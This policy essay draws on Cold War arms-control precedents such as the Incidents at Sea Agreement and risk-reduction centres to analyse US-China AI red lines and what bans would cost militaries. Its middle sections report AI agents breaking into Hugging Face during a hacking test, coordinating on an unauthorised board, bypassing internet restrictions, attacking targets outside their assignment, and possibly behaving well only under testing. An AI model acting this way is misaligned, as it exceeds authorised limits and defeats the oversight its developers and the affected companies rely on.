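The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 was much more specific. During the 1960s, American and Soviet forces often harassed each other at sea. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo 2012) lists low passes by aircraft, deliberate bumping and mock attacks. In May 1968, a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea while preparing for another close pass of the American carrier *Essex*, killing everyone on board. In late 1970, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, Moscow accepted a proposal for talks. The U.S. Navy secretary and the head of the Soviet navy signed the agreement in May 1972.

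The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement bars American and Soviet captains and pilots from simulating attacks on the other side's ships or aircraft, launching objects towards a passing ship, lighting up its bridge or performing aerobatics above it. Ships must also keep well clear of a carrier that is launching or recovering aircraft. An American captain who shines a searchlight at the bridge of a Soviet ship has broken the rule even if no accident follows. Some provisions leave room for judgement. For example, a ship that is watching another must stay far enough away to avoid the risk of collision, but the agreement does not specify a distance.

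The agreement is a modest example of rivals giving up conduct that had some military use. In one incident that Pedrozo describes, Soviet warships collided with the American destroyer *Walker*, which was trying to stop them from disrupting flights on the carrier *Hornet*. The agreement still let both navies shadow each other, which was probably more useful to them than the harassment. Vice Admiral Weinel, who led the American delegation at the first annual review in 1973, told his staff that both sides saw the foolishness of "games of chicken".

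Pedrozo, citing the retired admiral Eric McVadon, reports that incidents fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years. Winkler (2016), in *Trust Began with a Lie*, writes only that incidents "dropped off substantially" in the first decade. Neither explains who counted the incidents or what qualified as one. Relations were also unusually good in the early 1970s, so the navies might have become more careful even without an agreement.

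Periods of bad relations provide better evidence. During the 1973 war, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean, and Pedrozo reports no serious incident between them. In September 1983 the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner, and their navy then interfered with American and Japanese ships searching for the wreckage. The United States protested through the agreement's procedure. Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, recalled that the Soviets stopped, and another American admiral found them very conciliatory at the next annual review. This testimony comes only from the American side, but it describes a change in Soviet behaviour at one of the tensest moments of the Cold War.

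The annual reviews may have helped for reasons that had little to do with the rules. At the first, an airline had lost the Soviet delegation's luggage, and Weinel told his Soviet counterpart, Admiral Alekseyev, that the Americans had not finished searching it. This was untrue, but Alekseyev praised Weinel's honesty around Washington. Winkler credits the story with starting a productive relationship between the delegations. An American captain thought the Soviet navy also valued the agreement because dealing directly with the US Navy set it apart from the other Soviet services.

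A conduct ban leaves gaps wherever it fails to name an act, a place or an actor. Pedrozo, who helped negotiate a maritime agreement with China in the 1990s, opposes a Chinese version of the 1972 rules partly for this reason. The rules bind navies, but most Chinese harassment of American ships between 2005 and 2009 came from civilian agencies. When five Chinese vessels obstructed the American surveillance ship *Impeccable* in March 2009, only one belonged to the navy. Two cargo ships tried to snag its towed cable and then stopped in front of the American ship. Washington and Beijing also disagree about whether such ships may operate in China's exclusive economic zone at all, so they would struggle to agree on which conduct to forbid. The U.S. Naval Institute notes that their 1998 maritime agreement borrowed many provisions from the American-Soviet one but left out its system of special signals.

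### Telling the other side

States can also agree to warn each other about risky conduct instead of prohibiting it. Hotlines and launch notices are *confidence-building measures*, usually voluntary steps that reduce misunderstanding without limiting anyone's forces. In September 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed on a channel for AI incidents. War on the Rocks (2026) places it in this tradition, which began with the Washington-Moscow hotline of 1963. Washington and Moscow set up the hotline after the Cuban Missile Crisis and used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973.

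The Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971 came out of working groups attached to the SALT talks. Its text, reproduced in the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), addresses accidental nuclear war but does not ban accidents. Article 1 obliges each side to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use "as it deems necessary", so a government that thought its safeguards good enough could comply by leaving them as they were.

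The other articles are more definite. If an incident might lead to a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war, both sides must report it immediately, and the owner of the weapon must try to disarm or destroy it. They must also tell each other if their warning systems detect unidentified objects that could create such a risk. Each must announce in advance any launch of a missile that will leave its territory in the other's direction. This last duty is easy to check, because the other side can see the missile on radar and knows whether it received a notice.

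A duty to report one's own false alarms is harder to enforce. On 26 September 1983 the Soviet warning system mistakenly reported five American missile launches, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to escalate the alert. The 1971 agreement seems to have called for a message to Washington. But the false alarm became public only in the 1990s, so Moscow presumably never sent one. Sending one would have revealed a serious weakness in its defences to the country it most feared.

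After the crises of 1983, Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner pressed for a permanent link, with centres where officials would also discuss nuclear doctrine and help manage incidents. The narrower Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that the two governments agreed to in 1987 exchange the notices that other agreements require and have no role in managing crises, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1987). A separate agreement in 1988 added notices of long-range missile launches, which the earlier rules had covered only in part, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* (1988).

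In *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023) use two episodes to argue that the centers are valuable. On 11 September 2001, the United States raised its military alert level while the Pentagon's link to Moscow was down. An American official used the centers to tell Russia that the alert was not directed at it. In 1995, Norway notified the Russian foreign ministry of a research rocket launch, but the notice never reached the defence ministry. The Russian warning system detected the rocket, and President Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate their nuclear briefcases. Russia's center was in the defence ministry, so a notice sent there would probably have reached the right people.

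Gottemoeller and Zhukov concede that there is little public evidence that the centers have prevented an accidental escalation. Their appendix does show far more messages under a specific reporting duty than under a vague one. Between 2017 and 2022 the American center exchanged nearly 13,000 notices under New START, which specified the events each side had to report. In 2013 the two governments also agreed to use the centers for questions about cyber incidents "of national concern", in the words of the White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security*. The appendix lists only 26 cyber messages, including some to other countries in Europe. Cyber incidents were more common than that, so governments may have been unwilling to discuss them or unsure which ones to report.

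The best-known cyber message was the Obama administration's warning to Russia against interfering in the American presidential election, sent on 31 October 2016, eight days before the vote. According to a senior official quoted by NBC Philadelphia, the administration told Moscow that "the law for armed conflict" applied to actions in cyberspace. Some accounts say the message went over the hotline, but a press report quoted by Election Law Blog specifies the link between the centers, which is separate from the line reserved for heads of government. The administration used a channel built to clear up misunderstandings to threaten Russia over deliberate acts.

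The launch notices have continued despite much worse relations. Gottemoeller and Zhukov report that after Russia suspended New START in February 2023, both sides committed to keep sending them. Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Miscalculation*, conclude that modest and clearly defined agreements of this kind have been durable and successful. However, one would expect such rules to last, because they take away nothing a military needs and a state can still carry out a missile test as planned after announcing it.

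### Paying for the damage

An outcome rule can become expensive if the state responsible has to pay for the harm. Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, a state that launches a satellite must pay for any damage it causes on the ground, even if the state was not at fault, though the convention doesn't forbid satellites to fall on other countries. In January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite powered by a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada spent almost 14 million Canadian dollars on the search and clean-up and claimed about 6 million. In 1981 the Soviet Union paid 3 million to settle the claim, without admitting liability.

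Full liability would make the two navies in the example keep their distance without any rule against close sailing. If a navy had to repay its rival's whole loss from a clash, its expected loss would rise from 3 to 6 units a year, more than the 4 it gains. If it had to repay only a fifth, roughly the share of its costs that Canada recovered, its expected loss would be 3.6 units and it would keep sailing close.

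The Soviet Union also kept flying its reactor-powered satellites, which were militarily valuable because they tracked American warships by radar. It stopped launching them for about two years after the accident, added a backup system that separated the reactor core from the satellite, and then flew more of them until 1988. Embarrassment may have contributed more to the redesign than Canada's claim did. An outcome rule allows a state to keep such a capability and take more care with it, as the Soviets did, whereas a ban on reactors in orbit would have required them to give it up.

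When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later. By September, states had adopted a convention that requires a state to report a nuclear accident to any country the radiation might reach. The convention covers reactors, including military ones, but reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary. Most of its members therefore accepted a weaker duty to report nuclear weapons accidents than the one Washington and Moscow had already accepted toward each other in 1971.

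### What the AI red lines forbid

The best-known proposals for AI red lines mix outcomes and conduct. In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists, issued the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* in Beijing. It has five lines, each about what an AI system should not do or be able to do. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society manage, followed in September 2025. It urges governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 but endorses none in particular. By mid-2026 its website listed ten examples, six about how people use AI and four about how AI systems behave.

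| Source | Proposed rule, in brief | Type |
|---|---|---|
| IDAIS | No AI system can copy or improve itself without human approval and help | Outcome |
| IDAIS | No AI system acts to increase its power unduly | Outcome |
| IDAIS | No AI system greatly helps people design weapons of mass destruction | Outcome |
| IDAIS | No AI system can carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself | Outcome |
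| IDAIS | No AI system can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about these dangers | Outcome |
| Global Call | Don't delegate nuclear launch decisions to AI | Conduct |
| Global Call | Don't use lethal weapons that lack meaningful human control | Conduct |
| Global Call | Don't develop or deploy AI that can copy itself without authorisation | Conduct, defined by an ability |
| Global Call | Don't develop AI that people can't shut down at once if they lose control of it | Conduct, defined by an ability |
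| Global Call | Don't release, without controls, AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure | Conduct, defined by an ability |

An AI system that copies itself is performing an action, but an international agreement binds governments, and for a government the copying is something that happens, like a collision at sea. None of the five Beijing lines names an act that an official or a company must stop. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the statement as advocating a prohibition on *developing* such systems. That is a reasonable reading of what the scientists wanted, but a ban on development is a different rule from the one in the statement. A government could endorse the Beijing wording while its companies train ever more capable systems, as long as it believed that none had crossed a line yet.

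The Global Call's examples are closer to conduct bans because they forbid people to develop, deploy or release something, but a company may break several of them without knowing it. A pilot knows when he is performing aerobatics over a ship, whereas developers may discover only through testing, or after release, that a system can copy itself. Nobody can apply a rule against building such a system until someone has decided which tests to run, how often to run them and what result means that work must stop. The campaign leaves these decisions to later talks between scientists and diplomats.

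It also describes red lines as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree" and argues that this makes them feasible, though a sceptic would call it a weakness.

The Beijing statement does set out what governments and developers should do, but in a separate roadmap. It says governments should register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds, and developers should have to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines. Countries should lose access to global markets if an international audit finds that their rules fall short, and AI developers and government funders should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. These demands would restrict companies and governments even if no accident ever happened. How much military capability they would take away depends on how useful the restricted systems are to armed forces. A government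 could easily endorse the five lines and ignore the roadmap.

### Is a ban on the accident empty?

A critic could call outcome bans empty because governments would try to keep control of their own AI even without a treaty. A violation would become visible only once control was gone, when punishing the responsible state might be pointless. Until then, signatories could keep taking the risks that lead to a loss of control while sincerely claiming to comply. The Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War fits this description fairly well.

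Defenders of such a prohibition can reply that agreement on the outcome gives governments a basis for duties of care, notice and repair. If all of them have promised to prevent an accident, one can ask another what precautions it is taking, and the other can't answer that this is none of its business. But the precedents suggest that these duties have to be written down. The 1971 agreement specified when to send a message, while the 1973 agreement only required the two sides to consult.

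Repair seems the least promising of the three for loss of control. Canada could show that the Soviet Union had launched Cosmos 954, and the bill was tiny for a superpower. But investigators might be unable to trace an AI system that had spread across many networks, and a severe accident could cost more than any country could pay. Notice is more practical. Governments could agree to report, for example, any system that copies itself onto foreign computers without permission. The Soviet silence in 1983 and 1986 suggests that governments would be tempted to hide the incidents others most needed to hear about, so such a rule would work best where rivals had some chance of finding out themselves.

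A duty of care might become more demanding over time. Under the standard the International Court of Justice applied to genocide, a state must use the means reasonably available to it. If most leading developers began testing their systems for self-copying before release, a government that let its own companies skip the tests would find it harder to claim that it had done what it reasonably could, even though it had signed no agreement on testing. Neither the United States nor China accepts the court's compulsory jurisdiction, so diplomats would usually have to argue this without a judge to decide it.

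## Would a ban on losing control of AI cost a military anything?

A commander has no use for an AI system that obeys nobody. It might sink the wrong ship or carry on fighting after a ceasefire. A state would therefore want to control its own AI even if its rival didn't control theirs. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, urged the Trump administration to work with China partly because of this shared interest. They wrote that both countries obviously want humanity to survive, and that many experts think superintelligent systems that escape human control could threaten that.

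But this is an outcome ban, which states can sign while continuing the conduct that creates the risk. How much a military would lose by giving up that conduct depends on *coupling*, the degree to which the properties that make an AI system militarily useful also raise the risk of losing control of it. A program that plans fuel deliveries for an officer to approve is useful and poses little danger. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, might be able to hide in an enemy's network for weeks, but the same ability would help it hide from its own operators. If most military AI resembled the fuel planner, a military would lose very little under a ban.

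Brundage and Werner argue that AI capabilities and safety are "deeply intertwined" in practice, so rivals could not compete on every capability while sharing everything about safety.

### Working without supervision

An enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so a drone that can finish its mission alone is more useful. But the pilot can't call that drone back while the link is jammed. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes software that goes further by coordinating hundreds or thousands of machines at once. CSIS expects this software eventually to make decisions by itself, from detecting a target to choosing and using a weapon.

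The Pentagon requested about $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group for fiscal year 2027, roughly 240 times what the group had received before, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon's New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026). One reason for the request is the war in Ukraine, where drones have caused an estimated 70 percent of Russian casualties, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026).

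On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to spread robotic weapons through all the armed forces. The Pentagon called this a major expansion of its autonomous warfare capabilities, according to *Hegseth announces 6 major initiatives to transform US military* (Daily Excelsior, 2026). The command does not exist yet. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) gives a target date of 1 October 2027 and notes that the Pentagon still needs legislation from Congress. Each of the armed services will set up its own component, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

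This shows that armed forces will buy machines that work without supervision, but it is weak evidence that they will buy machines that might escape control. A drone that flies its last kilometre alone may hit the wrong truck, but it can't copy itself or deceive its makers. Bengio and colleagues are concerned with general-purpose AI. The link between military usefulness and the risk of losing control would become much stronger if the Pentagon put general-purpose systems in charge of the swarms.

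### Breaking into computers

Hacking skill is more closely tied to loss of control. Armed forces want AI that can break into enemy networks, and an AI system could use the same skill to escape the computers where its developers keep it.

Something like this happened in July 2026. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models online, disclosed on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. Four days later OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, found that its own agents had probably done it between 11 and 13 July, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI described the episode in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the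 main motive was to understand how the test was scored.

OpenAI moved to contain the agents, so this was far from the extreme case in which people can hardly regain control. But the company took nine days from the start of the attack to discover that its agents were probably responsible.

The UK AI Security Institute later tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, without the filters that normally block hacking requests. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that the model completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

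These figures count completed attacks, so they don't show whether Astra was more inclined to overstep its instructions or only more successful when it did. Either would be a problem for a military that wants the most skilled system. But two models from one company are too few to establish a general pattern, and no real network was at risk.

### Faster research and faster decisions

AI systems also increasingly help build their successors. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work. The estimate relies on ratings made by Anthropic's own models, so it is only a rough guide.

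A government gets better military systems sooner if its suppliers improve their models faster. But as AI does more of the research, fewer people may understand why each new system behaves as it does, and a fault in one model could pass to the next before anyone notices.

The Pentagon is in a hurry to adopt AI. In January 2026 Hegseth sent senior commanders an AI strategy headed "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance" from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. FPRI's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs. China's Diffusion Model* (2026) reports that the strategy aims at an "AI-first" fighting force and names seven projects to set the pace for everyone else. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes an instruction to "weaponize learning speed". The phrase refers to how quickly the armed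 forces adopt AI, rather than to AI that does research, but a department that judges itself by speed has little reason to ask its suppliers to slow down.

Speed also matters in battle, apparently to both rivals. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to decide faster than their adversaries. This is one outside analyst's judgement, and internal Chinese plans or exercise reports would be stronger evidence. But the same logic applies to any army. If an officer takes two minutes to check a machine's recommendation, the check is a useful safeguard when the enemy needs ten minutes to react, but it becomes a handicap when the enemy needs only one.

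### Keeping it secret

Secrecy stops a rival from preparing a defence, but it also means fewer outsiders look for faults. OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers only after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, and METR could then examine what had gone wrong. If the agents had belonged to a secret military project, the government responsible might never have admitted it, and the victim's government might have mistaken an accident for a deliberate attack.

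Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find and a ban harder to verify, but unlike the other properties, it doesn't make the AI itself more dangerous.

### What OpenAI's pauses cost

After the July attack, OpenAI slowed down several times. It announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

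About three weeks after that run resumed, an agent in a training run bypassed restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported in September that OpenAI then paused all other work in which its most capable models use tools, such as web browsers. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported the same month that the company had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

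OpenAI, a leading developer, accepted delays without any treaty. It had strong reasons of its own, since its agents had just broken into another company. But it acted after the accident, and a ban would be meant to make developers take precautions beforehand.

The pauses also show how a civilian safeguard can affect the armed forces. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes a system for military commanders that draws on leading commercial AI companies. If those companies have to test a model for three more months, the Pentagon may have to wait too. A government could exempt military versions, but then the ban would not cover some of the systems a rival worries about most.

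### A safeguard that takes three months

An example with invented numbers shows when a state would accept such a delay. Suppose two rivals each field a new AI system every year, and each system has a 2 percent chance of causing a grave accident during that year. A safeguard would halve this risk but take three months to apply. A state that waits loses 1 unit because its forces go without something useful, and another 4 if its rival doesn't wait and gains a head start. An accident hurts both states equally, whichever caused it.

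If an accident would do 300 units of harm to each country, a state's own safeguard spares it an average of 3 units a year. A state that used the safeguard alone would lose 5 units by doing so, so it goes without. If both states use the safeguard, each is spared 6 units, because the other's system is also safer, and loses only 1, because neither has a head start.

| Loss to each country from an accident | Result if only this state uses the safeguard | Result if both use it | Result if only the rival uses it |
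|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | −4.6 | −0.2 | 4.4 |
| 300 | −2 | 5 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 19 | 14 |

The baseline for all results is that neither state uses the safeguard. Each state gains from a joint rule if it would lose more than 50 units in an accident, but would adopt the safeguard alone only if it would lose more than 500. Above 500, a state would, strictly speaking, give up nothing under a ban on skipping the safeguard, since a sensible government would use the safeguard anyway. Between 50 and 500, the rule would make both states give up a faster system they would otherwise have built, but both would still be better off.

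In this middle range, the rule also needs verification. With a loss of 300, a state whose rival complies gets 5 by complying and 7 by secretly skipping the safeguard, so it has an incentive to cheat even if it trusts its rival. Brundage and Werner suggest that the United States and China could check each other's commitments by tracking the use of computing power. This might show whether a large training run had stopped for three months, but it would hardly show whether the engineers had spent that time testing the model properly. States could therefore verify a required pause more easily than careful testing.

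Governments would also disagree about the numbers. If officials thought the yearly risk was 0.2 percent, a state would not act alone even if the loss were 1,000, because the safeguard would cost it 5 units and save it only 1. A joint rule would still leave it ahead by 1. Two governments could therefore disagree in good faith about whether the same ban costs them anything.

The less two rivals trust each other's aims, the more each gives up by being careful. Brundage and Werner warn that Beijing might cut corners on safety if it came to see American AI as a threat to the Communist Party's rule. In the example, a government that feared for its survival might value a three-month head start at 40 units instead of 4. It would then refuse to act alone even with a loss of 1,000, and would get 50 by cheating on a joint rule compared with 19 by complying.

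### Would armies insist on control anyway?

One reply is that armed forces would want to keep control of AI even without a treaty, since they depend on obedience and would presumably reject software they expected to ignore orders. The Pentagon says its Agent Network can give commanders options "within seconds" but does not select or strike targets by itself. In the release, it also promises rigorous testing and says commanders remain in charge of every decision.

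This is a good argument against the idea that armies will hand everything over to machines. In the example, they already count some of the losses from an accident and will adopt the safeguards that are worthwhile to them. But they may not count the losses to other countries, and they want speed. A commander who chooses between options that AI agents prepared within seconds is formally in charge but can't easily discover what the agents left out. Liao thinks that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with people, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure.

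Ordinary military testing may also miss the faults that matter most for keeping control of AI. According to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026), the Pentagon will use exercises and, when possible, combat to decide which autonomous systems to expand rapidly. These trials should expose a drone that often hits the wrong target, but they are less likely to expose a system that behaves well whenever people are testing it, which is one way an AI system could undermine oversight.

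It is unclear how much testing the Pentagon will insist on. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth as saying that barriers in several areas, including "test and evaluation", are now operational risks, and that "we are blowing up these barriers". He may have meant obstacles to good testing, or tests that cause delay. GovCIO Media reports that a new board can waive any requirement that slows the delivery of AI, unless it is in a statute. The board might remove useless paperwork, but it could also remove a safety test that no law requires.

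The reply looks weakest for the most powerful systems. The Pentagon has renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, and its head, Cameron Stanley, says in an announcement reproduced by Soldier Systems that its mission is to use superintelligence to ensure "decisive military superiority". VOA quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, as finding it "hard to imagine" that humanity could keep control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. The two men may not have been talking about the same thing, because the Trump administration now uses "superintelligence" for AI in general. But if a military did seek the kind of system Wang describes, its usual insistence on obedience might not be enough to keep control.

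### Does the leader pay more?

A ban could also set one side back more than the other. Brundage and Werner wrote in 2025 that Chinese systems tended to match the best American ones some months later. Suppose the follower is six months behind, and a joint rule requires a three-month delay for any system above a certain capability level. The leader reaches that level first and stops for three months while the follower keeps working, so the lead shrinks to three months. It returns to six months only after the follower has reached the same level and waited three months too.

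The leader therefore delays first and relies on the follower's promise to delay later. If the agreement collapsed in between, the leader would have lost half its lead without getting the follower's delay in return. This is a real objection, and a leader would be sensible to ask for monitoring before its own delay begins. Starting both delays on the same day would keep the gap at six months, but the follower might be pausing work on systems that weren't yet dangerous.

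Some safeguards that don't involve a delay would be harder on the follower than on the leader. If developers had to run a second AI system to monitor the first, they would need more computing power. According to Brundage and Werner, China has plenty of skilled engineers but lacks scale, and American export controls limit its access to advanced chips. A monitoring rule might therefore slow Chinese developers more than American ones.

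The leader may also have more to gain from safety, since it is usually the first to run systems capable of causing a grave accident. OpenAI, not a slower competitor, had to explain the attack on Hugging Face. But many of the people arguing for speed in Washington worry more about moving too slowly, and think even a short delay would do serious harm. The Cipher Brief's *Pentagon's Bet on Autonomous Warfare* warns that time to change is running out and that delay would leave the United States with an expensive, manned fleet in an age of cheap, intelligent swarms.

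### Five possible lines

How much a ban would disadvantage a military thus depends heavily on which conduct it covers. The table compares five candidate bans. The ratings are judgements based on the likely uses of such systems, since no government has published an estimate of how much these rules would disadvantage its armed forces.

| Proposed line | Does anybody intend the forbidden thing? | What conduct would have to stop? | Military use of that conduct | How intrusive would checks be? |
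|---|---|---|---|---|
| No self-replication without permission | Hardly anybody | Running capable agents without tests or secure isolation | Low to moderate | Moderate for commercial models, high for military ones |
| No AI-directed development of successors without human approval | Possibly, as research becomes more automated | Letting AI choose and run major research steps alone | Low now, potentially very high | Very high |
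| No autonomous cyberattack | Probably some armed forces | Letting agents choose targets and attack without an order | High | Very high, and often useless |
| Reliable shutdown | Nobody wants an unstoppable system | Fielding systems that people can't reach or haven't shown they can stop | Low in data centres, high on the battlefield | Moderate to high |
| Human decision on nuclear use | Very few, if any | Giving AI the authority to launch | Low for most nuclear states | Very high |

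A ban on self-replication would barely restrict a military if it forbade only unauthorised copying. A cyber force might want software that spreads through an enemy's network, but it would want to give the order itself. The precautions would be more of a burden, and the break-in at Hugging Face suggests that they would have to be stricter than OpenAI's were. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes that authorised auditors test models before release for dangers that include loss of human control, using standards set by a neutral technical body. This could work for commercial models, but neither government is likely to give its secret military models to an auditor its rival trusts. For those models, compliance would depend mostly on each side's own interest in keeping control.

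A rule on AI-directed research would deprive a military of little in 2026, because people at Anthropic still supervised the work that Claude led. It could deprive a military of much more within a few years if automated research began to produce much better systems than human teams could. States signing the rule could not know how much they were giving up, as with the early limits on bombing from the air. They could also easily comply only on paper, by having an official approve each step without understanding it. To check whether the approval meant anything, an inspector would have to read the laboratory's most valuable research.

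Giving up autonomous cyberattack would be the clearest military sacrifice. CSIS expects coordinating software to choose and use weapons that include "non-kinetic" ones, a term that usually covers jamming and hacking. MacCarthy writes that American officials suspect Chinese entities could use advanced American models to attack infrastructure in the United States, and that Chinese leaders fear similar attacks by the Americans. Both governments might therefore prefer a ban, but it would be very hard to verify. Checks beforehand would reveal each side's best hacking methods, and after an attack the victim might not be able to tell whether a person had ordered it. Vaynman and Volpe put cyber weapons in their dead zone for much the same reasons.

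A military would lose almost nothing by being able to shut down an AI system in a data centre, where the operator can cut the power, provided the system hasn't already spread elsewhere. Shutdown is harder on the battlefield, because an enemy who learns the radio signal that stops an army's drones can stop them too. Designers could instead make each drone stop after a fixed time unless it receives permission to continue, but then the enemy could defeat a whole swarm by jamming the permission signal. A rule that covered only systems in data centres would avoid most of these problems. A broader rule would make armies give up some of the drones they most want, and showing a rival that the off switch works might also show the rival how to use it.

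A state would give up the least military advantage by accepting the rule on nuclear weapons, at least if it expects its leaders and enough of its weapons to survive a first strike. A state that feared losing its leaders in the first minutes of a war might see some value in automatic retaliation. Checking compliance would be extremely intrusive, because inspectors would have to examine the systems that transmit launch orders. But checking would matter less than for the other rules, since most governments would keep the decision to launch for themselves whatever their rivals did.

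Even a rule that a human must decide could require a military sacrifice if it also covered the information behind the decision. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov was useful because he doubted his warning system. A president who has a few minutes to decide and sees only an AI system's assessment of an attack would satisfy a rule that only requires a human to decide. To give the president a real chance to disagree, a government might also have to maintain a separate source of warning and accept a slower response, and its generals might well object.

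## What have the United States and China agreed on AI, and what did it cost them?

Of the five candidate bans, only the rule about nuclear weapons appears in written statements by both the US and Chinese governments. When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, both affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's account. The Chinese account includes the same point. The two governments published separate summaries and signed nothing.

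They reached two more understandings in 2026, one about warning each other of AI incidents and one about keeping humans involved in military decisions.

### Human control of nuclear launch

As far as anyone has shown, neither government had to stop anything after the Lima statement. The United States had already promised in its 2022 nuclear policy review to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons. No one has published evidence that China planned to let software launch a missile, and its ruling party guards its control over the armed forces so closely that it would be unlikely to be the first to do so. A sceptic can therefore say that the statement ruled out something neither side planned. It also included no way to check compliance.

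Defenders of the agreement point out that China had never said this before. Britain and France had made promises similar to the American one, and in May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. China agreed six months later. If Beijing now automated its launch decisions, it would contradict its own published statement.

Both readings can be true, since one is about what China gave up and the other is about what it told the United States. How much China revealed depends on why it had been silent. If Chinese planners had been keeping the option open, the statement told the United States something new. But Beijing often declines to repeat American wording, and it prefers to ask other nuclear powers to promise never to use nuclear weapons first. If that was why it had been silent, the statement revealed little about Chinese military plans.

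The promise may also become harder for China to keep. The Pentagon believes China is moving towards launching its missiles on warning of an attack, before the enemy's warheads land. That would leave Chinese leaders only minutes to decide, so automation would look more useful to them than when they kept most of their forces at low readiness.

### A dialogue and a warning channel

In May 2026 President Trump visited Beijing, and he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi visited Washington in September, and this time both governments published a text.

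The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American version, a White House fact sheet. The fact sheet announces a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents the Chinese State Council's version alongside it. The two are nearly identical, but the Chinese version puts the next exchange "in" November rather than "by" November, and calls the subject AI throughout.

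The White House also announced that the two leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, "super intelligence", but the Chinese government did not use it in its own text.

Neither text requires either country to stop doing anything. Trump had more or less promised this beforehand. Arab News' *US, China to set up ‘communication channel’ for AI incidents* quotes him as writing that AI would be a big topic at the summit but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too. Few governments say so openly that they expect an agreement to change nothing they do. Xi said at the White House that AI must always stay under human control. That is much more cautious in tone, but it doesn't commit China to any particular step.

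China's Ministry of Commerce placed the dialogue under the two countries' trade talks, not a military channel. Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead those talks and had already held a first session by then (Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). The two governments are dealing with communication between their armed forces separately, and agreed in September to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Officials who negotiate tariffs can pass on a warning about a runaway AI system, but they have no authority over what an army builds. The dialogue might also suffer when trade relations worsen, and at the same summit the leaders extended their trade truce by only two months.

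In a November speech, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sharing test methods could put a country at a disadvantage, because a good test of a model's hacking ability also reveals which abilities that country thinks are important. But Bessent did not say that either side was obliged to share them.

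### What counts as an incident?

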